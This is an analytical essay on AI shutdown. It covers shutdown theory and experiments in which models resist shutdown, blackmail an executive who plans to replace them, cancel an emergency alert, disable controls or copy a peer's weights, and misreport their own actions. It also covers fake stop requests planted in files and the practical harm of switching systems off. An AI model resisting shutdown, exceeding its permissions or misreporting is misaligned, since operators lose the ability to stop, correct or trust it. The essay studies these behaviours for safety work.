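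This is a problem for anyone supervising an experienced system. A model that has planned electricity repairs well for years has good grounds for confidence, and during a disruption its supervisors have poor information and failing phone lines. Both give the model less reason to wait for them, just when people may most need it to stop. The result also assumes that the robot's goal is to do what is best for the human. A robot with some other goal may have no reason to wait.

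### Thornley's theorem

The philosopher Elliott Thornley (2024) set designers a problem with three parts. They should build an agent that shuts down when someone presses a button, doesn't try to prevent or cause the pressing, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. Thornley then proved that these are hard to combine. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026), the philosopher David Thorstad sets out the six assumptions behind the main theorem. In plain words, they are:

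- The agent's preference between two options doesn't depend on what else is on offer.
- If it likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, it likes A at least as much as C.
- Between two gambles on the same outcomes, it favours the one with the better odds of the outcome it prefers.
- Shifting probability between outcomes that it likes equally makes no difference to it.
- It predicts what it would choose later and plans backwards from there.
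- It cares about what happens afterwards, and is indifferent to whether it tampered with the button along the way.

Under these assumptions, an agent that prefers what it expects to happen if the button stays unpressed will reliably try to stop anyone from pressing it, and an agent with the opposite preference will try just as reliably to get it pressed. Suppose an agent values staying on at 10 and shutdown at 4. If it leaves the button alone, there is a 50% chance that someone presses it, so the expected value is 7. If interfering cuts that chance to 10%, the expected value rises to 9.4. The agent would interfere even if doing so lowered that value by 2, to 7.4.

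A competent agent has preferences between most outcomes, so it will usually have a preference about being shut down. According to *The Law of Stop* (2026), a legal study of interruptible AI, patience and the ability to discriminate between options make an agent useful but can also strengthen its incentive to manipulate the shutdown button.

The first five assumptions are familiar from decision theory, though philosophers have challenged several of them. Designers would most like to make the sixth false, by training an agent to dislike tampering with the button for its own sake, but Thornley argues that this would be difficult.

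### Maths problems with a shutdown warning

*Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, 2026) tested thirteen language models in more than 100,000 trials. Each model had to solve a list of simple maths problems, running a command to fetch each one. Partway through, it received a message that running the command again would start a script to shut it down. The model could accept this and ask for the next problem, or interfere with the script and carry on. The researchers counted a model as resisting if it managed to answer later problems.

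Thorstad reports that the three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted shutdown in 88% to 95% of trials when they had no instruction about it. When the user's prompt told them to comply with shutdown, GPT-5's rate fell to 0% and o3's to 2%, but Grok 4's fell only to 72%. Telling Grok 4 to comply even if this interrupted its task lowered its rate to 67%. The rate dropped to 2% when the prompt added that complying should take priority "over literally any other instruction".

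The models were less likely to obey an explicit instruction not to interfere with shutdown when it was in the system prompt, which holds the developer's standing instructions, than when it was in the user's message. This surprised the researchers, and it is a problem for operators, who would normally put a rule about shutdown in the system prompt. Even with the instruction, models resisted shutdown up to 97% of the time.

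In Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda (2025) asked whether the models were trying to survive or were just confused about which instruction took priority. They built a similar environment and ran Gemini 2.5 Pro 1,000 times under each condition. They counted a run as compliant only if the model immediately requested the next task, which triggered the shutdown.

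| Condition | Gemini 2.5 Pro complied at once |
|---|---|
| No advance instruction about shutdown | 7% |
| Told to comply if a shutdown message arrives | 84% |
| Told that shutdown comes before everything else, and to keep requesting tasks | 100% |
| The same, and told that a newer model will replace it | 100% |
| Shutdown requested only after the maths is finished | 100% |

The 7% figure overstates Gemini's resistance to shutdown, because the strict measure also counted runs in which the model tried to submit its answers early or looked around before complying. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini made no attempt to avoid shutdown in 500 runs under the clearer instructions. When Gemini failed to comply after an advance instruction, its written reasoning always mentioned finishing the task or saving its progress. In 89% of those failures, the reasoning also included speculation that the shutdown message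 might be part of the puzzle.

Rajamanoharan and Nanda concluded that the environment provides little evidence of a survival drive, though they did not rule out a mild preference for survival. They saw a risk of accidents from ambiguous instructions. They also found their own clarified prompts more effective than Palisade Research's, which came from an earlier version of Schlatter and colleagues' work. A developer would find it hard to predict which wording would work.

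A commenter on Google DeepMind's post reasonably objected that a model that obeys a clear instruction may still have worked out that shutdown would get in the way of its task, but may give the instruction more weight. On this view, Schlatter and colleagues' models behaved as Omohundro predicted, on a small scale, by removing an obstacle to their task. The maths experiments can't establish how a model would weigh an instruction against a goal it prioritised more than solving maths problems.

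### Blackmail under threat of replacement

In 2025, Anthropic researchers led by Aengus Lynch ran experiments with much higher stakes for the models. They tested 16 models as email agents in a simulated company, as Salib (2025) describes in *AI Might Let You Die to Save Itself*. In one version, the agent's goal was to promote American industrial competitiveness. The company's emails showed that an executive called Kyle planned to replace the agent that afternoon, and that he was having an affair.

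Five leading models from five companies blackmailed Kyle in 79% to 96% of runs. In control runs without a threat of replacement, no model blackmailed anyone. In a more extreme version, Kyle was trapped in a server room that was running out of oxygen, and the agent could cancel the emergency alert. The models cancelled it about 60% of the time on average, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 was the only one that never did.

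The researchers deliberately left the models few alternatives. In some versions, the emails showed that colleagues had already tried and failed to change Kyle's mind. Salib expects that many models would otherwise have tried persuasion first. The models may also have recognised that the situation was fictional. When the researchers asked them to consider this possibility before acting, the models behaved better in the runs where they suspected a test. Tests may therefore underestimate how badly a model would behave when it thinks the situation is real.

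The wording of the prompt may explain part of the result. According to Kahn's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026), Google DeepMind researchers found in March 2026 that scheming for self-preservation fell to almost nothing once they removed language that stressed the importance of the goal. They added that businesses hardly ever use such language. However, prompts that stress a goal can't be the only cause, because Salib reports high rates of blackmail even in versions that gave the agent no explicit goal and promised that its replacement would share its aims.

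### Stop requests in ordinary work

Most real shutdowns will involve an agent doing routine work, with no compromising information about anyone. *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) tests such cases by turning any recorded agent session into a shutdown test. It replays the session up to some point, inserts a request to stop, and records the model's response. The model can stop, postpone, refuse or carry on working. It can also ask the test software to check whether the request has the trusted operator's digital signature. Without such a check, a model that ignores a stop request might have good reason to think that an attacker sent it.

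The researchers tested seven recent models on 50 sessions from each of three collections: software bug fixes, command-line tasks, and real developers' conversations with coding agents. They tried each of six versions of the request at ten points in each session, for a total of 63,000 tests. The models failed to stop in 0.8% of the tests on bug fixes, 3.6% on command-line tasks, and 1.4% on developers' conversations.

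A smaller experiment had no signature check and included fake stop requests hidden in files and data that the agents read while working. Obeying these requests would be a mistake. The table shows the results for command-line tasks.

| Model | Failed to stop, signature check available | Failed to stop, no signature check | Stopped for a fake request, out of 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 |
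| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 |

Without a way to check who sent a request, a model has to risk either obeying a fake shutdown request or ignoring a real one. Gemini 3.1 Pro usually stopped for real requests, but almost anyone who could give it text could stop it too. Claude Fable 5 was hard to fool but kept working after nearly a quarter of the genuine requests. A signature check greatly reduced the failures for most models, but the service that verifies signatures can itself fail. If a flood takes out that service, the operator of the electricity system has to rely on the model behaving as shown in the third column.

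Some models kept working after confirming that the shutdown request was genuine. This accounted for 61% of the failures on developers' conversations, though there were few failures overall. Kimi K3 verified one request and then postponed the shutdown because its fix was complete but not yet submitted. Another request said that 95% of its budget was gone and told it to stop, but Kimi K3 treated this as a reason to hurry. On command-line tasks, the most common stated reason for not stopping was that the request looked suspicious, although few of the models that gave this reason used the signature check. Without the check, the agent kept working in 77% of failures without refusing or asking for more time, so an operator who watched only for refusals would miss these cases.

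Even a low rate of noncompliance matters when many instances are running. If an operator sent a stop request to 10,000 instances and 0.3% failed to comply, about 30 would still be working.

### When the model can reach the controls

*ShutdownMod* gives a model no way to tamper with the shutdown itself, but some of the tests in *Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) allow it. *Instrumental Choices* uses seven realistic computing tasks, each with an official procedure and a shortcut that the rules usually prohibit. In one task, the agent has to finish an analysis before the operator decommissions its machine, and the shortcut is to subvert the shutdown controls. Other shortcuts have nothing to do with shutdown, such as taking computing credits from another team.

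Ten models took the shortcut in a combined 86 of 1,680 runs, or 5.1%. Two Gemini models accounted for 57 of those runs, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 never took it. Telling the models that success was critical made no difference. Violations rose most, from 4 to 37 out of 210, when the researchers blocked the official procedure so that only the shortcut could finish the job. This fits the blackmail experiments, where the models also had few other ways to succeed.

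The researchers reviewed the traces and confirmed that 83 of the 86 cases were deliberate shortcuts to complete the task. In 69 of them, before acting, the model had opened the relevant policy or another document that stated the limits. The researchers also could not rely on what models reported afterwards. In one run, Gemini 3.1 Pro changed the controls that would have stopped the job, which the rules permitted, and then wrote that it had avoided changing them.

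Models may also be biased when they only have to give an opinion. *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) measured how often a model's judgement about replacing a system with a better one shifted towards self-preservation. A consistent judge would score 0%. Several otherwise capable models scored about 40% to 50%, and a Claude Sonnet model scored lowest, at 3.5%. The bias was strongest when the replacement was only slightly better, as is common with software upgrades. An operator shouldn't ask a model whether to retire it.

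### Models that protect other models

A company may use one AI agent to supervise others, and a shutdown may then depend on the supervisor's honesty. Yujin Potter, Dawn Song and colleagues tested this in 2026 with seven models. According to Kahn, each model had to assess another model's work or manage the server that held its weights, and doing the job properly would lead to the other model's shutdown. The prompt did not ask the supervisor to prevent the shutdown.

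All seven models tested protected another model from shutdown in some runs, by inflating its scores, disabling the shutdown mechanism or copying its weights elsewhere. Gemini 3 Flash disabled the mechanism in 99.7% of trials when the records showed that the two models had worked well together. Gemini 3 Pro disabled its own shutdown mechanism in 31% of trials when another model was present and in 1% when it was alone. Claude Haiku 4.5 tended to object openly, refusing the task and arguing that the other model deserved an appeal.

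Song told Kahn that the team doesn't know why the models do this. *Peer preservation in LLMs*, which replicated the study on five models, confirmed that models protect their peers, and do so more after a good working relationship. It did not confirm how often this happens. Its rates for Gemini 3 Flash differed from the original by more than 20 percentage points, and Potter's team also got different results when it ran that model again. The replication then replaced the AI colleague with a human employee who would lose their job after a bad review. The models protected the human about as much as the AI, which makes loyalty among AIs a less likely explanation for the behavior.

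That makes the behaviour look more like misplaced kindness than a conspiracy, but it would still obstruct a shutdown. The replication resembles a real case from 2026, in which OpenAI's internal agents took unauthorised actions to help one another while hacking the AI company Hugging Face. An operator shutting down a group of agents should therefore not send the order through one of them.

### Thorstad's objections

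Thorstad thinks the arguments and experiments support much less than many AI safety researchers believe. Thorstad questions the specific claim that it is hard to design a competent agent that will accept shutdown when its actions would lead to an existential catastrophe, such as human extinction. Thorstad doesn't dispute that some models resist shutdown in some situations, or that some future ones probably will.

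Thorstad objects to the argument from instrumental convergence because an agent can have many goals. Staying on might help with one of them and conflict with another, such as respect for what people want. Most goals would also suffer if the agent caused a catastrophe. Anyone predicting that an agent will resist shutdown has to say what its goals are and how much each one counts, which the general argument doesn't do. This objection is sound, but it also means that having some good goals doesn't show that a model is safe, because how much each goal counts matters just as much.

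Thorstad replies to Thornley that an agent might prefer to keep running until someone asks it to stop, much as a dog would rather eat something disgusting it has picked up but drops it when asked. The agent's preference might change because the request is evidence that something may be wrong, and because an agent that cares about human wishes will dislike defying one. The agent would then no longer satisfy Thornley's sixth assumption.

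The off-switch numbers offer a way to check how much the evidence alone can do. Suppose again that the action has a 5% chance of being harmful, and that the supervisor decides wrongly 20% of the time. A request to stop raises the agent's estimate of harm to

(0.05 × 0.8) ÷ (0.05 × 0.8 + 0.95 × 0.2) = 17%.

Continuing is then worth about 0.83 × 10 − 0.17 × 20 = 4.8, still more than the zero it gets for stopping, so the agent carries on even after taking the request into account. If the harmful outcome is −100 instead of −20, continuing is worth 4.5 before the request and about −9 after it, so the agent works until someone objects and then stops.

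A shutdown request is therefore most persuasive as evidence when the agent knows that a mistake could be catastrophic, which is the case that interests Thorstad. It is less persuasive when the harm would be serious but limited, such as a city losing power for a night because of a bad repair plan. Operators need to be able to stop a system in those cases too. An agent with a real concern for human wishes would let them, but designers would have to create that concern and check that it was there. Thornley's essay *The shutdown problem* argues that designers may fail to create an agent that always does what people want, and that without a better understanding of models' internals they would struggle to tell whether they had succeeded.

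Thorstad also criticises a theorem in Krakovna and Kramar's *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023) about an agent in a situation unlike any in its training. For any set of learned rewards that makes shutdown the best choice there, they construct another that swaps the reward for shutting down with the reward for some state the agent can keep returning to. Both sets are consistent with the agent's training. If all such sets are equally likely and there are many states to return to, the agent will probably avoid shutdown. Thorstad replies that models do generalise to new situations, so a model that has learned not to steal a garden snake is also unlikely to steal an albino one. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) objects to related theorems on the ground that facts about most possible values reveal little about how a particular agent will behave.

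The *ShutdownMod* results favour Thorstad on this point. If all rewards that fit the training were equally likely, the models should rarely comply in unfamiliar settings, but they complied in more than 96% of the tests. The training didn't carry over perfectly, though, as Qwen's failure rate rose from 0.9% on bug fixes to 11.7% on command-line tasks.

Thorstad argues that Schlatter and colleagues studied a single harmless task, that most of the trouble came from Grok 4, and that Rajamanoharan and Nanda removed the resistance by clarifying the instructions. The last point is weaker than it looks, because Rajamanoharan and Nanda tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3 and o4-mini but not Grok 4, which had resisted shutdown the most. Biyani and colleagues have since tested many more tasks and found failures in all three collections, mostly at low rates, though none of their tests involved a catastrophe either.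 So far, the evidence supports Thorstad's view that clear and well-authenticated shutdown requests usually work, but it doesn't support relying on them alone.

### Designs that accept shutdown

Thornley's own solution is an agent with no preference between running for a short time and a long time. It prefers doing well to doing badly within a run of any given length, but it doesn't trade one length against another, so it gains nothing by delaying its shutdown. Carissa Cullen, Thornley and colleagues (2026) trained agents this way in small grid worlds, where an agent collects coins and can press a button that makes the game longer. As Thorstad explains, they scored each agent on two measures. Neutrality is −Σ p log₂ p, where p is the probability of each run length. With two possible lengths, an agent that picks each half the time scores 1, and one that picks the longer run 90% of the time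 scores 0.47. Usefulness is the share of available coins the agent collects, given the length of its run. The trained agents scored close to the maximum on both.

Thorstad objects that a neutral agent will pass up large benefits. Suppose an agent can collect one coin in a short game and 100 in a long one. An ordinary agent extends the game and collects 100. A neutral agent extends it half the time and averages 50.5, yet still gets the highest possible score for usefulness. Thorstad calls this kind of loss a safety tax and doubts that it is worth accepting until there is better evidence of the danger.

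The agent does perform worse, but on decisions that an operator may not want it to make anyway. In Thorstad's example, the agent loses coins because it doesn't reliably extend its own running time. An operator could decide how long the agent runs and leave restarts to ordinary software, as data centres already do. The loss in performance would be harder to avoid where the agent has to protect its own operation as part of the job, as the electricity planner does during a cyberattack.

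In *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*, Conitzer proposes making shutdown the AI's main goal. The AI would run inside two nested sandboxes, which are closed computing environments, with an off switch between them. The inner sandbox should be just weak enough that any AI with dangerous abilities could break out, reach the switch and turn itself off. A less capable AI couldn't reach the switch, so it would work on the secondary goal people gave it.

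The design could fail if the AI causes damage in order to be shut down, or manipulates people into shutting it down. Goldstein and Robinson (2024) argue in *Shutdown-seeking AI* that the risk of manipulation is less serious than it seems. Conitzer also worries that operators would respond to each shutdown by strengthening the inner sandbox and restarting the AI, and that people might come to depend on a system that had never managed to switch itself off. If the electricity planner then became able to switch itself off, it would do so at once, leaving no time to arrange a replacement.

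In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) return to the off-switch game and look for conditions under which blocking a shutdown is never the AI's best choice. Their approach relies on the AI staying uncertain about what people want and treating some outcomes as impossible to compare. As with the original game, designers would still have to train a real model to reason that way.

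Companies mostly rely on written rules. In September 2026, THE Journal reported on Microsoft's draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct, which requires models to accept shutdown and to fail a task rather than work around the rules. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training. Anthropic trains Claude on a document it calls a constitution. Kahn notes that Anthropic also promises in this document to preserve the weights of retired models, and suggests that this might give Claude the idea that preventing deletion is important.

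Rules help, at least when the model receives them at the right time. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues repeated their blocked tasks with the two Gemini models, which took the prohibited shortcut in 13 of 18 runs. Reminding the models of the policy cut this to 4, as did giving them an approved way to report that they were stuck, which would take an operator very little effort. A model that obeys the rules will also leave some jobs unfinished. When GPT-5.5 couldn't close a budget gap by permitted means, it reported the shortfall and stopped.

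### What to vary, and what a pass leaves open

A good test should vary the wording of the request, the reason given for it and when in the session it arrives. In *ShutdownMod*, DeepSeek V4 Pro's failure rate on bug fixes rose from 1.6% near the start of a session to 6.1% near the end, while Qwen's failure rate on command-line tasks fell from 21.6% to 2.9%, so a test at one fixed point would have been misleading for both. Testers should also move the shutdown rule between the system prompt and the user's message, block the approved way of finishing the task, and include fake requests so that a model can't pass by stopping whenever anyone asks.

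The test should look like ordinary work. Biyani and colleagues had two other models estimate the probability that each transcript came from a test. The estimates averaged 0.95 and 0.98 for transcripts based on standard benchmarks, and 0.79 for those based on developers' conversations, close to the 0.81 for transcripts of real use. These estimates come from other models, and the tested model may respond to different cues.

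A model that never resists shutdown in testing may still do so occasionally. If it complies in all of n independent runs, a tester can be 95% confident only that its failure rate is below about 3 ÷ n. Gemini 2.5 Pro complied in all 1,000 runs, which puts the bound at about 0.3%. This bound applies only to situations like the one tested, and Rajamanoharan and Nanda warn that resistance could reappear in a modified environment.

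A model may pass because the test gave it nothing to protect. Biyani and colleagues tested only goals the model received during the session, which leaves out any unwanted goals it may have picked up in training. They also point out that an agent could manipulate its operator into never asking it to shut down, and would count as fully compliant. To catch this, a tester has to let the agent influence whether the request is sent, and watch what it does before any request arrives.

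A model's decision to stop also doesn't stop the system. In *ShutdownMod*, a model stopped by choosing the right reply, and no process had to end. On a real system, a controller may replace an instance that exits on request, and the new instance won't have seen the request.

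## Working out what a shutdown would break

When an agent stops, people may be left waiting for its work. An operator can find out in advance who those people are, how long they can wait and what they would do instead. Otherwise the people deciding on a shutdown have to rely on guesses, many of them from users who want to keep the system.

### Mapping who depends on it

Every program that calls a model does so through an account, so the operator can start by using its own records to list which accounts used the model, how often and when. The list should cover at least a year, because some services run only at tax time or when schools enrol pupils.

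A list of a model's customers will miss some users, because a customer may have built the model into a product and sold it on. US defence contractors faced this problem in 2026, when the Pentagon told them to find and remove everything supplied by Anthropic. Breaking Defense's *Air Force pushing contractors to purge Anthropic by Sept. 1* (2026) points out that software companies subcontract to one another, so a user may not know that an application relies on Anthropic. Engineers have a crude way to find hidden users, called a scream test, in which they switch something off for a few minutes and see who complains.

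For each service that relies on the AI system, the operator needs to know how long people can do without the service, what would replace it, how long the replacement takes to start and how long it can keep running. The operator also needs a list of people who can do the work by hand, with the date each last did it. The fallback must not depend on the AI system, so staff need a way to search the emergency manual without asking the model. Two services also can't both count on the same few retired staff to take over.

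### A payments office, hour by hour

A hypothetical office pays a weekly benefit to 60,000 people, 12,000 each weekday. AI agents process 1,200 new claims and changes a day, prepare the payments and answer the phone. The office once had 180 staff and now has 40, of whom 15 can still work out claims by hand, each completing 16 a day.

| Service | How long people can wait | Fallback | Time to start it | How long it holds |
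|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekly payments | 8 hours, until the bank's 16:00 deadline | Repeat last week's amounts | 3 hours | About four weeks |
| Urgent claims, 150 a day | One day | 15 caseworkers calculate by hand | 1 hour | Several weeks |
| Other claims, 1,050 a day | Three weeks | The same 15 people, in the time they have left | 1 hour | It never catches up |
| Phone calls, 1,500 a day | One hour | The other 25 staff answer | Minutes | Several weeks, with long queues |

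Suppose the office stops its agents at 08:00 on a Monday. That day's payments are already in people's accounts, so at first nobody outside the office notices. When the phone lines open at 09:00, the 25 staff can take about 40 calls each over the day, and 500 callers won't get through.

At 10:30 a supervisor discovers that the service for checking changed bank details has stopped too. Another company runs it, and nobody at the office knew it used the same model. The office freezes payments to recently changed accounts, because a thief may have changed them.

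The manager can wait for the agents to come back only until 13:00, because repeating last week's payments takes three hours and the bank needs the file by 16:00. If the file goes out in time, 12,000 people get paid on Tuesday, but about 600 of them get the wrong amount because their circumstances have changed. When a ransomware attack took the payroll company Kronos offline in December 2021, many employers repeated an earlier pay run and corrected the errors later.

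After that the damage builds slowly. The caseworkers finish 240 claims a day, the urgent ones first, so the queue grows by 960 a day. By Friday evening 4,800 claims are waiting and about 2,400 people have had the wrong payment. If each week's changes affect a random 5% of recipients and nobody updates the file, nearly a fifth of payments will be wrong after four weeks. A replacement system that arrived the following Monday and handled 1,600 claims a day would shorten the queue by only 400 a day, so it would need 12 working days to clear the five days' backlog.

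A service gets through a shutdown if its fallback starts before people run out of time and lasts until a permanent replacement is ready. The office can start its payments fallback with five hours to spare, but the fallback won't last long enough if the replacement takes much longer than four weeks. The electricity operator in the scenario is worse off because its old planning office no longer exists and it has no fallback.

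### The CrowdStrike failure

The best measure of a sudden, large-scale loss of computer systems comes from a failure of ordinary security software. On 19 July 2024, CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to its customers' Windows computers. Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million of them crashed, less than 1% of all Windows machines. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but many of the crashed computers couldn't start up far enough to receive a fix, so people had to repair them by hand.

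Airlines grounded flights, and researchers led by Jeffrey Tully later detected disruptions at 759 of 2,232 US hospitals. Parametrix, which insures against outages, estimated the direct losses of the largest US companies at $5.4 billion. Most big airlines recovered within a few days, but Delta took longer and cancelled about 7,000 flights, partly because its crew-scheduling software could not catch up with the changes. Much of the damage came from the backlog, as in the payments office.

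A planned shutdown could do less harm than the CrowdStrike outage, because the operator can give notice, choose a quiet hour and leave the customers' computers working. But it could be permanent if officials shut down an AI system because they think it is dangerous. CrowdStrike's customers could cancel a day's appointments because they knew they would get their machines back.

### How fast people lose the skill

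The human fallback gets weaker while the system is running, because people stop practising. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a clinical study by Budzyń and colleagues, published in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology* in August 2025. They compared colonoscopies that doctors performed without AI at four Polish centres in the three months before the centres introduced AI support and the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 patients after, a relative drop of about a fifth.

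The study was observational, so something other than AI use that changed between the two periods may explain part of the drop. Workload is one candidate, because hurried doctors find less and the centres performed 1,382 colonoscopies in the second period, including those with AI, compared with 795 in the first. Doctors were also still using the AI for other patients, so the study can't show whether they would recover their skill after a few weeks without it, which is what someone planning a shutdown would most want to know.

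Even if AI caused the whole drop, these doctors would be a good fallback, because they still found most of what they had found before. An organisation has a much bigger problem if it has dismissed its experts than if they are only out of practice.

### The Pentagon's attempt to drop Claude

Replacing an AI system can take months even when the person in charge wants it gone. Early in 2026, Anthropic's Claude was the only large language model publicly known to run on the Pentagon's classified networks. Anthropic wanted its contract to rule out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon refused these limits. According to WBHM's *President Trump bans Anthropic from use in government systems*, President Trump ordered the government on 27 February to stop using the company's products, with a six-month phase-out.

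Officials had expected Claude to be difficult to remove. One conceded to Axios that it would be hard to replace quickly because rival models were behind it in specialised government work (*Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute*, 2026). Another told Axios that it would be "an enormous pain in the ass to disentangle" (*Pentagon threatens Anthropic punishment*, 2026).

Claude wasn't deeply embedded in the Pentagon's software. Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* quotes Lauren Kahn, a Georgetown University researcher and former Pentagon official, describing it as something like a chatbot on top of existing software, with no connection to weapons. A source close to the defence software company Palantir said installing a different model was simple. The slow part was rebuilding what people had attached to Claude, getting security approval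 for its replacement and retraining users. Kahn also worried that staff would keep checking for Claude's familiar mistakes while the new model made different ones.

Many users didn't want to switch from Claude. Air Force Times' *Hegseth wants Pentagon to dump Claude* (2026) describes some "slow-rolling" the change because they were still building automated workflows with it. The chief information officer of one federal agency planned to delay in the hope of a settlement. Some staff who did stop using Claude went back to searching large datasets by hand in Excel. Palantir had to rebuild parts of Maven, a platform for intelligence analysis and weapons targeting. The head of one contractor said certifying a replacement system could take 12 to 18 months.

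Meanwhile, US forces were using Claude in the war with Iran. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026) reports that in mid-March the Pentagon's chief digital officer said it would take more than a month just to start moving those operations to another model. According to Breaking Defense, the deadline slipped from 27 August to 2 September and then to 29 September, as each new memo restarted the countdown. The Air Force took until 21 May to issue its own order, which was less than a page long.

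The Pentagon also allowed exemptions where "no viable alternative exists", according to Reuters' *Pentagon opens door to exempt Anthropic use beyond 6-month ramp-down, memo says* (2026). CBS News' *Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology* adds that only one official could grant them. Breaking Defense's *Trump memo on AI aims to avoid repeat of Anthropic debacle* (2026) reports that the National Security Agency was still using Anthropic's Claude Mythos in June. Such exemptions are sensible in wartime, but they keep a system running where people depend on it most, and those would be among the most important places to stop it if the system itself were the danger.

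On 10 September, 195 days after the order, the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, said that about 90% of the classified work had moved to other models and that the rest would follow by the end of the month. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) also quotes him as saying that Maven had moved months earlier and that its users preferred the newer models. Michael had led the negotiations with Anthropic and had an interest in describing the change as a success. But if his figures are roughly right, the contractor's estimate of 12 to 18 months was too pessimistic for most of these systems. Agencies that had stalled in the hope of a reversal did not get one from the federal appeals court, which upheld the blacklisting on 25 September, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

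So a determined government could, in about half a year, remove a model that many of its users wanted to keep. But it replaced Claude with other AI models and never had to do without AI. In an emergency it would have had much less time. The hypothetical payments office would have failed during a replacement this slow, because its fallback lasts only four weeks.

### Users, firms and agencies that want it kept

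People will also defend a system that they could easily replace. On 7 August 2025 OpenAI released GPT-5 and removed the older GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Users protested at once, some as if they had lost a friend. Within about a day OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to bring GPT-4o back for paying customers, and the company did so. Developers could still use GPT-4o through OpenAI's programming interface, and everybody else had a newer model, so habit and attachment probably caused most of the protest.

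OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, with two weeks' notice. By then, the company said, only about 0.1% of users chose it on a given day. Users protested again, but this time OpenAI went ahead. Waiting for demand to fall made the withdrawal much easier, but a company could not wait that long to shut down a system that was doing harm.

People whose income depends on a system are likely to oppose a shutdown more strongly and in a more organised way. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, imagines an "AI-loyalist" bloc of AI companies, their employees, and the service and infrastructure firms that depend on them, with the money and political influence to defend the system and make further dependence seem normal. This is speculation, since no such bloc has yet fought a shutdown, but the incentives are familiar from other industries. Each member of the bloc knows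 exactly what they would lose in a shutdown, while the benefit is spread thinly over everyone else, and if the shutdown works, nobody will see the disaster it prevented. Jedlička also notes that sunk costs and organisational routines often make technologies hard to reverse, even when they aren't the best available.

Agencies themselves create routines that depend on AI. One US official told Vincent that staff must run work through AI at least once before bringing it into the official's office. At the time, the Pentagon was working to drop its main AI supplier.

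Governments can also write their dependence on AI into the rules. In June 2026 President Trump signed a memorandum on AI in national security. It requires agencies to end contracts with AI companies that repeatedly limit government use of their technology, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*. The Next Web's *Trump signs memo putting ‘most advanced AI’ into military hands* describes a ban on vendors "pulling the plug". A government has good reason to stop a supplier from disabling its systems during a war. But the supplier may also be the first to learn that its model is dangerous, and the ban discourages it from acting on that knowledge.

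An operator should be sceptical when users claim they can't do without a system. Some will be right, and switching the system off for a morning is a better way to find out which ones than asking them.

### Institutions that no longer need people

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, apply a similar argument to whole economies and states. They think institutions serve people fairly well partly because people steer them deliberately, by voting and by choosing what to buy, and partly because institutions need people as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. They suspect the second reason matters more, but is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen institutions that don't need people. Even a dictator has to keep the security forces loyal, since they are human and can refuse orders.

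AI could remove governments' need for people's work and cooperation. If machines do most of the work, governments will collect their taxes from AI profits, and strikes will put little pressure on them. If machines also do the policing, there will be no human officers to refuse orders. Elections may continue, but politicians will depend on AI to draft laws and even to explain them. These changes also reinforce one another, because companies that gain from automation can spend the proceeds on influencing policy and public opinion. None of this requires an AI system to seek power, and the paper argues that making each system do what its designers intend wouldn't be enough to prevent it.

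If the argument is right, the public will have less power to make the government switch a system off, and a government that depends on revenue from the system will have a strong reason to keep it running.

The main historical evidence comes from rentier states, which live on income such as oil revenue and so rely less on taxing their citizens. *Position* (2026), a paper in favour of taxing AI, uses the same comparison, but claims that most people in Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. This is wrong for Saudi Arabia and Oman, where the state has spent heavily on its citizens while giving them little say in government. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one. The comparison is therefore better evidence that citizens would lose political influence than that they would lose income. It also suggests that strong institutions can survive if they exist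 before the money arrives.

Automation can also keep complaints from reaching the people in charge. *The Chancellor Trap* (2026) discusses an automated system, evidently Australia's Robodebt scheme, that issued debt notices to welfare recipients and presumed the notices were correct. The paper argues that a manual bureaucracy would have collapsed under the complaints much sooner. That may be so, but legal challenges did lead the government to abandon the scheme, well before the Royal Commission that investigated it. This still took several years, and the scheme did a great deal of harm in the meantime.

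Kulveit and colleagues argue that votes will count for less once the state no longer needs the voters. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a legal paper, replies that humans will keep the power to vote for representatives and regulate AI, but this doesn't fully answer the argument. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* considers this kind of disempowerment about a tenth as likely as an extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI. It also asks why people couldn't deal with the problems as they emerge, and argues that handing decisions to well-aligned AI could be an improvement because humans can be selfish and incompetent.

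In a discussion under *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, one of Kulveit's co-authors replied to a related objection by saying that people might fail to coordinate even if each had a perfectly loyal AI representative. The co-author gave the example of small states in an arms race, whose brilliant AI diplomats might only find cleverer ways to threaten one another. The co-author wasn't certain, and said it depends on whether such problems get easier or harder as everyone becomes smarter together.

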